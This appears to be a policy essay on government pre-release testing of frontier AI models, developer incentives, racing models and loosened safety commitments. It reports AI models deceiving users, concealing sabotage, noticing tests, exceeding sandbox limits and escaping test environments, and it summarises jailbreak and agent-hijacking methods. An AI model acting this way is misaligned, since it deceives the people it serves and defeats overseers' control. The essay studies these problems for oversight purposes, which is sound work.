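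The September episode may look like a failure of commercial incentives. Four weeks before the launch, AISI had attributed nearly all the unauthorised actions in its hacking test to Mythos 5, and a company might well prefer not to give its next model to the same testers after such a result.

But the American government strongly influenced who could use these models. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access at home and abroad. The company also had reason to be careful about foreign users, because the commerce secretary had restricted foreign access to two of its models in June.

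The official who spoke to Politico said the government had asked to test every new frontier model first. If so, the request probably covered Mythos 5.1, although Politico's report came out more than three weeks after the launch. British testing would still have been possible under such a policy. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time, perhaps because American agencies had already finished testing it. AISI had also tested Mythos 5, even though Anthropic limited that model to selected American organisations after a government review. Ticong asks why Mythos 5.1 was different, and neither Anthropic nor the British government has publicly explained.

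Worries about the security of testing may partly explain why the model was withheld. Anthropic and AISI had both suspended some hacking tests after the July incident, which would explain why AISI did not run a new hacking simulation. But these worries do little to explain why the model was also withheld from safer tests, such as questions about biology.

Later events also count against the idea that Anthropic wanted to punish AISI or avoid its criticism. In October the two organisations coordinated the publication of their inquiries into Mythos 5, and in November the system card for 5.2 included AISI's work. AISI regained access after the White House had reversed its request and AISI had tightened its security. Either change could explain this, and it is unclear from the timing which mattered more.

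The most likely explanation is therefore that American policy, perhaps combined with concern about security, kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. But Anthropic chose the release date, and even if it could not give AISI a copy in August, it could have postponed the launch until AISI had tested the model. No law required it to wait, and waiting would have given its competitors more time.

A British testing law would have changed Anthropic's choice but would not have settled the conflict between the two governments. The company would have faced a legal duty in Britain and an informal request from the US government. It might have kept Fable 5.1 out of Britain until American officials allowed AISI to test it.

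Government pressure can also increase access. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the US centre in May 2026, a day after reports that the administration was considering government approval of new models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These developers had reason to fear stricter oversight, as did OpenAI and Anthropic when they signed their agreements in 2024, so the agreements are weak evidence that firms would submit their models without that fear.

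### What the findings have changed

The best evidence that developers act on results comes from 2025. The US centre, then called CAISI, found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses software and websites on a person's behalf. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that, under certain conditions, an attacker could take remote control of a user's session and impersonate them. CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following the wrong person's instructions. Its demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

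AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took longer and led to broader changes. OpenAI changed its products, how it enforced its policies, and how it trained the filters that detect dangerous requests.

Anthropic made deeper changes after both institutes attacked the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers got past these filters with hidden instructions, ciphers and other disguises. They also found universal jailbreaks and used automated methods to improve their attacks. Anthropic improved particular filters, and some findings led it to restructure its whole system of safeguards. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI credits the two companies with giving the in-depth access this work required.

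These cases are good evidence that government testers can find faults the developer has missed and that the developer may then fix them. They are less useful for estimating how often this happens. Both companies chose which examples to include in the accounts they published in September 2025, and neither had much reason to mention any recommendation it had rejected. The fixes were also less disruptive than missing a launch date, so a company that repairs a software flaw in a day might still refuse to hold back a profitable model for three months.

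AISI's 2026 incident seems to have changed how Anthropic describes its models. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low". It said it was more uncertain after recent reports, including AISI's, of how its models had behaved in hacking tests.

Mythos 5.1 also behaved somewhat better in an Anthropic simulation that Ticong describes, taking severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. AISI published its incident report only four weeks before Mythos 5.1 launched, so Anthropic may have made much of this improvement before it read the findings.

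Releases that an institute's results delayed are much harder to find. Political officials started the two largest interruptions of 2026, the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6. The US centre tested GPT-5.6 further while only approved partners could use it, but the delay had begun before the centre reported those results. OpenAI halted a later model after it fell short in the company's own tests, without waiting for a government finding.

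A test result can influence a release without anyone outside learning of it. A company might spend another week on its safeguards after a warning from AISI, and would not have to announce this. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that institutes get faults fixed, but not that they can persuade a developer to hold back a model.

### Releases that went ahead with open problems

Developers regularly release models whose safeguards an expert can break. They can fix a jailbreak that AISI reports, but have not been able to show that no others exist. If release required a perfect test result, few of these models would have gone on sale.

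In a test before its release in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview sometimes continued sabotage that another AI system had begun, and AISI could not explain why the model often concealed this from the user. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls AISI's findings a troubling pattern. It also cites Anthropic's report that, in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

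Anthropic released the model only to selected organisations, so fewer people could misuse it. The restriction was less useful against sabotage by the model itself, because those organisations included businesses and agencies whose systems matter most.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, and in September published unfavourable results on simulated supply-chain attacks. It is not clear when OpenAI learned of these results. If AISI told OpenAI before the launch, the company either judged the problem acceptable or thought its safeguards would contain it. If AISI finished its analysis after the launch, the results came too late to affect the first release.

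The clearest case is Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September, before either the company or AISI had published an explanation of why the model's predecessor had attacked real people. By 10 September Anthropic had disclosed the 30% rate in its simulation and was still reviewing the transcripts of AISI's test. Anthropic and AISI published their inquiries more than seven weeks after the launch. During outside testing before the launch, Mythos 5.1 had also used a flaw in its closed environment to read files it was not supposed to access. Anthropic reported this and rated its severity as low.

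Anthropic may have been right to release the model. It had tightened its monitoring, the new model did better than the old one in simulation, and a delay can leave customers using a worse model. But Anthropic made this judgement itself, with money at stake and without AISI testing the new model. Under a licensing law, the company would have had to persuade a regulator that the remaining problems were acceptable.

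### Why secrecy about testing matters

Customers, investors and legislators can't put pressure on a developer for avoiding testing unless they know about it. The Financial Times revealed that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 after people familiar with the matter spoke to the newspaper. If they had kept quiet, a bank choosing between Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra might not have known that AISI had tested only GPT-6 Astra.

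The public could not tell from the British government's reply in January 2026 whether a company had refused or had cooperated in confidence. This is unfair to companies that cooperate, because they get little credit for it, and it helps those that refuse, because readers may assume that AISI tests all the leading models. The uncertainty is greater in the United States, where customers cannot tell from the US centre's published total of evaluations whether it tested a particular product before release.

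Some secrecy is justified. If AISI announced that it had received a new model, competitors would learn that a launch was near. Detailed results could help criminals find weaknesses that the developer has not yet fixed. But once the model has been released, confirming that it was tested carries neither risk.

On the day of each major release, AISI could publish whether it had access to the model beforehand, for how long, and with which safeguards turned off. The US centre could do the same for unclassified tests. A developer that had declined to submit its model would then have to explain why to customers and to Parliament or Congress, even if the institutes kept the test results confidential.

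The institutes might hesitate to publish such a list because they depend on the companies it would embarrass. A developer might also refuse to sign an agreement if every later refusal would become public. Governments could reduce this risk by asking all the leading developers to accept the same terms, so that no company could avoid attention by staying out. For a release such as Opus 5.5, the list would also have to show whether the company had refused or another government had intervened.

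## When competition and reputation reward safety, in theory

A developer that holds back a finished model for testing gives up sales and may lose customers to a rival. In return, an accident becomes less likely, and customers may trust the company more. If the developer considers only its own finances, it will wait when

*d* × *L* + *T* > *C*

Here *d* is how much the probability of an accident falls once the developer fixes what the testers find, *L* is the developer's own loss if an accident happens, *T* is the value of any gain in trust, and *C* is the cost of the delay.

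Replacing *L* with *S*, the loss to society as a whole, shows whether waiting is worthwhile for everybody. *S* is the developer's own loss plus the harm to outsiders (the externality). When the externality is large, a developer can have good financial reasons to refuse a test that would benefit the public.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a 30-day delay costs a developer $300 million and cuts the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. If a disaster would cost the developer $20 billion, waiting is worth 0.005 × $20 billion, or $100 million, to the developer. It will release the model at once unless it expects to gain at least another $200 million from greater trust. If a disaster would cost society $200 billion, waiting is worth $1 billion to society, more than three times what the delay costs.

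A more thorough test would not change the developer's mind. Even if 30 days of testing removed the whole 1% risk, the developer would gain only $200 million, while the delay would cost $300 million at $10 million a day. A faster test might change its mind, because the developer would accept one that achieved the original reduction in risk in less than 10 days.

The conclusion also depends on the size of the risk, which nobody can measure well. If waiting reduced the chance of a disaster only from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would be worth $100 million to society, and the developer would be right to release the model. A company and an institute can therefore disagree about a delay even if both care about the public.

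### Liability, insurance and limited assets

A law can raise *L* by making the developer pay for harm to others, as the SAFE AI Act would in some cases. If the developer had to pay for the whole $200 billion loss and could afford it, waiting would be worth as much to the company as to society.

But the victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm. In the example, $180 billion of the loss falls on outsiders. If they had only a one-in-ten chance of winning in court, liability would add $18 billion to the developer's expected loss from a disaster. Waiting would then be worth $190 million, which is still too little.

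The developer may also be unable to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that liability beyond a firm's assets gives it no further reason to be careful. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. A developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so waiting is worth at most $250 million to its owners, and they release the model.

This problem is smaller for the leading companies. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion in 2026, so its owners could lose the full amount of a $200 billion award. But much of a developer's value comes from expected future sales. If a disaster destroyed those expectations, a court could take little from the company, so the threat of a lawsuit would give the owners little extra reason to prevent the disaster.

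Strict liability makes a firm pay for any harm it causes, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it took too little care. Shavell found that the negligence rule gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose a court would accept the 30-day test as sufficient care. If the $50 billion developer skips the test, it has a 1% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $500 million. If it waits, it escapes liability and has only a 0.5% chance of losing the $20 billion in business, an expected loss of $100 million. Waiting now saves $400 million, which is more than the $300 million it costs.

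A negligence rule could therefore make voluntary testing profitable, but only if courts accepted an institute's test as evidence of care. The institutes, however, decline to certify any model as safe.

Insurance can also bring the developer's interests closer to the public's. An insurer that covered the $180 billion of harm to outsiders would have to charge at least $1.8 billion if the risk were 1%, and $900 million if it were 0.5%. If it offered the lower premium for a tested model, the developer would save $900 million on insurance and $100 million on its own expected losses. The total, $1 billion, equals the value to society of waiting.

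But a developer with few assets has little reason to buy such a policy, because much of the premium would cover harm that victims would otherwise bear. Lawmakers could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that this tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe their level of care, and less careful if insurers cannot. Compulsory insurance may also keep firms with few assets out of the market. Government test results could help insurers set premiums, but only if insurers were allowed to see them.

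### The race to release first

Much of the $300 million may come from losing customers to a rival during the delay. If every developer waited, the delay might cost each only $80 million. Waiting would then be worthwhile even with a loss of $20 billion at stake, so developers could prefer a rule that binds them all over having no rule, even though none of them would wait alone.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can win by being more capable or less safe. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

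A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, its payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing to be as bad as a disaster. For companies, *e* can represent how much of the profit goes to whoever finishes first.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Capabilities range from 0 to *μ*, and there are *n* teams:

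- If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*.
- Winning instead of letting another team win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- The team wins in one case out of *n*, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of a disaster, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*.

The gain and the cost balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this comes to 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. The value of *μ* shows how much skill matters compared with carelessness. At *μ* = 2, the difference between the best and worst possible teams is twice the advantage that a team can get by abandoning all precautions. With that value and the maximum enmity, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

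| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. For five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, halving enmity reduces the risk from 60% to 20%.

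The race is more dangerous when teams know how their abilities compare. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts its own safety precautions to stay ahead. If this is right, an institute that publishes comparisons of models' abilities could increase the danger.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a good deal, such as different levels of enmity between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in that model a disaster hurts all the firms equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes the opposite, that a careless developer risks only its own progress. Real accidents probably fall between the two. Armstrong and colleagues also give no weight to bystanders, so even a choice that is best for all the teams could be too risky for the public.

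The model also leaves out customers. A reader in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety to make AI effective in the real world, and proposed adding a government regulator to the model. The first point applies more to business software than to the danger that an AI system will help somebody make a weapon.

### When rivals slow down without a law

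Teams in the Armstrong model choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other. A newer paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can see each other's progress and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

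If this risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At levels in between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. They are more likely to hold back if they are patient or if safety knowledge advances faster. A voluntary accord could help in the middle range if it convinced each firm that the other would hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) makes the related argument that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

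The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model restrain themselves because a disaster would ruin them. They would have no such reason to prevent a disaster that killed many people but left the developer in business. The model's case for relying on commercial interests is therefore strongest for disasters that would also destroy the companies.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much safety a developer would demand in return for a month's delay. In the main scenario, three developers race towards AI that surpasses human scientists. A developer acting alone accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the risk of catastrophe added up over time, by at least 8.3 percentage points. The three together would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.25 points. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing the market. The threshold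 for a developer acting alone rises with the number of rivals, from 5.0 points with one to 10.6 with three.

If a single developer slowed to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals would reduce the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%. The total risk would fall only 27% as much as it would under a rule that bound everyone. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

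Gan's figures illustrate a scenario and do not measure real companies. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and sets the strength of competition to match an assumed pace of research. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, a developer acting alone demands about seven times as much safety as the group, down from 33 times at 75%. Gan also models slower research, but a developer can keep researching while it waits for test results. A month of testing should therefore set a developer back less than a month's delay does in Gan's model.

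Theoretical models differ on whether rivals should know each other's capabilities. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond. Their assumption that firms can react to each other is more realistic for companies that release new AI models every few months. Openness about capabilities is therefore more likely to help than to harm, provided that developers can slow down when they see a rival doing so.

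### When silence counts as bad news

The trust a developer gains from testing, *T* in the inequality, depends on whether customers can tell tested models from untested ones. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how a market could reveal such differences without forcing sellers to disclose them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box of apples who may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six", a sensible buyer expects exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects an empty box.

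The same reasoning applies to three AI developers. Suppose customers who knew the test results would pay $120,000 a year for Firm A's model, $60,000 for Firm B's and $30,000 for Firm C's. If no firm publishes its results, customers know these three values but not which firm has which, so they pay the average, $70,000, for any of the models.

Firm A publishes because it can do better that way, and it gets $120,000. Customers now know that the two silent firms' models are worth $45,000 on average, so Firm B publishes too and gets $60,000. Customers can then tell from Firm C's silence that it has the worst model, and it gets $30,000 whether it publishes or not. Customers learn the quality of all three models without a law requiring disclosure, and a developer would gain nothing by refusing testing.

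This result depends on publication being free. If testing and the delay cost each firm the equivalent of $35,000 per customer, firm A still publishes, because $85,000 is better than $70,000. Firm B would be left with $25,000, less than customers would pay even for the worst model, so it stays silent. Customers then pay $45,000 for either B's model or C's, and C gains $15,000 per customer from B's silence. Grossman warned readers to treat the case against disclosure laws with "extreme caution" where disclosure is costly, as it is when testing delays a release by a month.

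Customers must also be able to verify what a firm publishes. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best in the world. A developer's claim that its model is safe is like the doctor's boast, though the developer can prove the narrower claim that an institute's experts spent 30 hours attacking its safeguards.

Results must also be comparable. A buyer can't rank two models if one had a larger computing budget in testing or the testers saw only an early version. Developers also choose what to include in their system cards. Readers of these cards are in much the same position as the imagined investor in Milgrom's (2008) *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, who listens to a company present its audited accounts and an impressive demonstration. Readers may not know enough about AI to notice which test is missing.

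Customers can take a developer's silence as a sign of bad results only if they know it had results it could have published. Otherwise, a firm with bad results can pass for one with no results. At present, the public often can't tell which models the institutes have tested.

Some customers will not notice when a firm publishes no results, and a few attentive customers are not enough to make the system work. Suppose four out of five customers pay the average of $70,000 for any model without published results, and the fifth assumes the worst and pays $30,000. Firm B then gets an average of $62,000 by staying silent, more than the $60,000 it would get by publishing.

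Disclosure also doesn't remove the externality, because even perfectly informed customers pay only for the safety they want for themselves. Some may even welcome a worrying test result, since a model that scores high on a hacking test may also be good at finding flaws in their own software.

Grossman suggests warranties where buyers can't check quality directly. A developer could promise to compensate customers for damage its AI agents do, and that promise would cost less for a developer with a more reliable model. But the warranty is worth no more than the company can pay, and it would protect only customers unless the developer extended it to others.

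Reputation can reduce the need for regulation when sellers know more than buyers, but *Limits of Market Discipline* (Arbel, 2019) advises great caution in relying on reputation to replace the law.

### When one developer's accident harms the others

When one developer has a disaster, its rivals could gain its customers. But they could also be hurt if the public loses confidence in AI generally or the government restricts the whole industry. Developers have a reason to police each other when they expect a rival's disaster to hurt them more than it helps them.

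In the earlier example, suppose a disaster at one developer would also cost each of three rivals $15 billion, after counting any customers they gained. A 30-day delay would then be worth $225 million to the rivals combined and $100 million to the developer. The total of $325 million exceeds the $300 million cost, so the four companies together would gain from a delay that the developer would refuse on its own. They could agree that everyone must wait, which would also cost less because nobody would get ahead.

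*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) gives two main reasons why one firm's error harms others. Outsiders may be unable to tell careful firms from careless ones, so they think worse of them all. Governments may also find it easier to impose one policy on a whole industry. A major crisis strengthens both effects, because people start to see small accidents as signs of a larger danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, the head of a nuclear industry body said each plant's licensee was "a hostage of each other licensee".

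Firms that share a reputation may not protect it, because each benefits from the others' efforts whether or not it contributes. Barnett and King cite research by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that people can protect a shared resource if they can negotiate rules, observe one another and enforce what they agreed. AI developers can negotiate, but they can't easily see what happens inside a rival's laboratory, and competition law may prevent an industry body from punishing a member.

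An industry's reputation may also depend on its worst member. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* argues that this is increasingly common. In that case, five careful developers could do little to protect their reputations from a careless sixth, and the sixth may have the least interest in joining their scheme. The White House accord has this weakness, since no Chinese developer signed it.

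Firms that police one another can also protect their profits without preventing accidents. Barnett and King point out that an industry body may ward off regulation by lobbying or by reassuring the public. For membership to be a credible sign of safety, the body needs rules that poor performers find too expensive to follow, and usually an outside auditor to check compliance. Good firms must also gain enough from membership to justify the cost, so customers or governments must reward members and penalise the rest. In the AI industry, government testers could do some of the checking, since they have no products to sell.

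Publishing reliable test results for each developer would help customers reward the careful ones, but it would also weaken the incentives that come from a shared reputation. An accident at a careless company would do less damage to its competitors, so they would have less reason to police it, unless they still expected the government to punish the whole industry.

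## How firms have behaved when safety cost them money

In 2026, two leading AI developers held back models they could legally have sold. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Each company had also loosened a written safety promise since spring 2025.

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

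Claude Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a model card without selling the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and the company announced no plans for a commercial release. Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic also offered partners up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits cost Anthropic only the computing power that partners use, so the expense was probably well below $100 million.

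The lost sales are harder to estimate because Anthropic published no figure. It put the closely related Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, so it gave up about two months of revenue from its best model while OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5.

Some people suspected that Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview as a publicity stunt. Reddit users cited by InfoQ (2026) recalled that OpenAI had announced GPT-2 in 2019 and then withheld it on safety grounds. Another sceptic suggested that Mythos Preview might be extremely expensive and no better than other models at ordinary work. If so, Anthropic would have lost little by keeping it off the market.

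AISI's tests are evidence that the danger was not invented, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not tell whether the model was much better at finding those flaws. The restriction could still have been good advertising, because the partners were large companies that might later become customers.

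No law required the decision, and no government is known to have requested it. Trump signed his executive order on advanced models eight weeks later, and its "trusted partners" resemble the partners Anthropic had already chosen. Mythos Preview is therefore the best example so far of a developer giving up sales mainly to protect people outside the company, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue it lost.

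### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

Before OpenAI's September decision, its models had broken into Hugging Face during a July test. On 7 August, the company said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

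Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described these changes. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to sell next. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

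OpenAI said that monitoring its models takes extra computing power, equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. If it spends $10 million running those models, it spends about another $2 million monitoring them. Unlike the cost of a two-week pause, this expense continues for as long as the monitoring does.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because its monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

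During this second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). These faults were in the model's own conduct, so better filters against criminal users would not have fixed them.

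Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that news of the cancellation broke the day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of the lost revenue. But it planned to build later versions on the same base model and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers probably waited only a few weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra.

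No official is known to have ordered the cancellation, but OpenAI was under much more pressure than Anthropic had been in April. The White House was about to hold its meeting with AI executives, and in June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. In August the European Union had gained new powers over models sold there. According to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a bill in Congress would have required companies to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI also had reason to expect lawsuits. EconoTimes reported that California sued it in November over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents had escaped from testing environments.

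OpenAI also had a direct interest in being careful, since the July attack had begun inside its own systems. A developer suffers much more of the damage when a model gets out of control on the developer's own network than when a stranger uses the model to attack a hospital. OpenAI's caution over Astra is therefore weaker evidence of how it would act if the danger fell almost entirely on outsiders.

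OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not join its August pause. A few days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had published a 186-page report arguing that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. By mid-September the four biggest developers had all endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), but they had not agreed on how much slower.

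OpenAI now wants rules that bind all developers. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared safety standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company describes its pause as a competitive cost and argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks for government interventions "that shift incentives". This request suggests that OpenAI does not think the market already rewards caution enough.

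### Promises that developers loosened

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the early versions defined levels of capability and the protections each level required, and that Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not provide those protections.

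On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released the third version, which dropped the promise (Anthropic, 2026). Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told Time magazine that making commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had formally kept the promise for almost two and a half years and removed it as its models became more dangerous.

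Six weeks later Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway. A company can restrain itself without having promised to, but outsiders then can't predict when it will. Employees and journalists could hold Anthropic to the standard in its old policy, but under the new one they have to rely more on the company's judgement at the time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since 8 July. It separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans and requires risk reports, with provision for external review. It also makes competitors' behaviour a formal part of the policy, in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

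In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model "without comparable safeguards". The clause applies only if overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder, but OpenAI would judge whether that condition was met. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of another change, which made testing for the ability to spread disinformation voluntary.

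This judgement would be difficult because a second model that helps criminals make a weapon could add risk even if a rival has already released one. It could be cheaper, easier to use or better at the task. If several developers assumed that their models added little risk because a rival's was already available, the least careful developer could lower the standard for the rest.

Google DeepMind has a similar reservation. In its February 2025 framework, it warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

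Developers also keep the final decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for models that reach a "High" threshold, and during development too for those that reach "Critical". A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions, and nobody outside the company can enforce the thresholds.

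OpenAI applied its framework to Astra in August 2026, which is good evidence that such documents can affect decisions. The company also found the framework inadequate and began to rewrite it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the GPT-6.1 announcement, calls for developers to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it. The company was still working on a framework to formalize these practices.

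Developers now publish some information partly because of the law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's transparency law and the European code of practice. OpenAI would find it harder to quietly drop a promise in that document than one in a purely voluntary policy, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework.

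Developers have broken some promises without changing them. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that year that the team had never received anything like that amount. OpenAI also greatly shortened its safety reviews after GPT-4, according to reports cited by The Decoder. The Financial Times wrote in April 2025 that some testers had only days for work that had once taken months. Elon Musk's xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework and published one in August.

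Most of these lapses happened while the danger still looked theoretical. Developers added more testing and monitoring in 2026, after agents had attacked real companies, so they seem to respond more reliably to visible accidents than to forecasts.

### How developers score against their promises

In July 2023 seven developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing, security and reporting their models' limits. More companies signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) scored 16 of the companies by checking their public records against detailed criteria based on the commitments.

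The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. On securing model weights against theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. A developer could protect its model weights well but still score zero if it didn't say how, partly to avoid helping thieves. The low average on security is therefore weak evidence that companies protected their weights poorly, but much better evidence that outsiders could not check whether companies were keeping their commitments two years after making them.

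The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes a broader AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies in six areas, using 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range.

Experts' grades depend on what they value, and the institute that chose them wants stricter regulation, so the ranking is more informative than the grades. The three leaders were also the three developers known to submit models to AISI, so developers that are willing to accept testing may also be more careful in general. The December edition came out before the incidents of 2026, so it can't show whether they changed anyone's behaviour.

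Neither study tests whether a commitment caused a company to do more. A developer could score well by promising only what it already planned to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in 2025 that developers' policies shared many elements, including conditions for halting development. Similar wording does not show that a company would halt when its own conditions were met, as Anthropic's later change of policy illustrates.

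### What customers, investors, insurers and staff have done

The best evidence of pressure comes from staff. OpenAI lost several people responsible for safety and ethics in 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the August pause. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning of the threat AI poses to humanity, and leading executives soon called for slower development.

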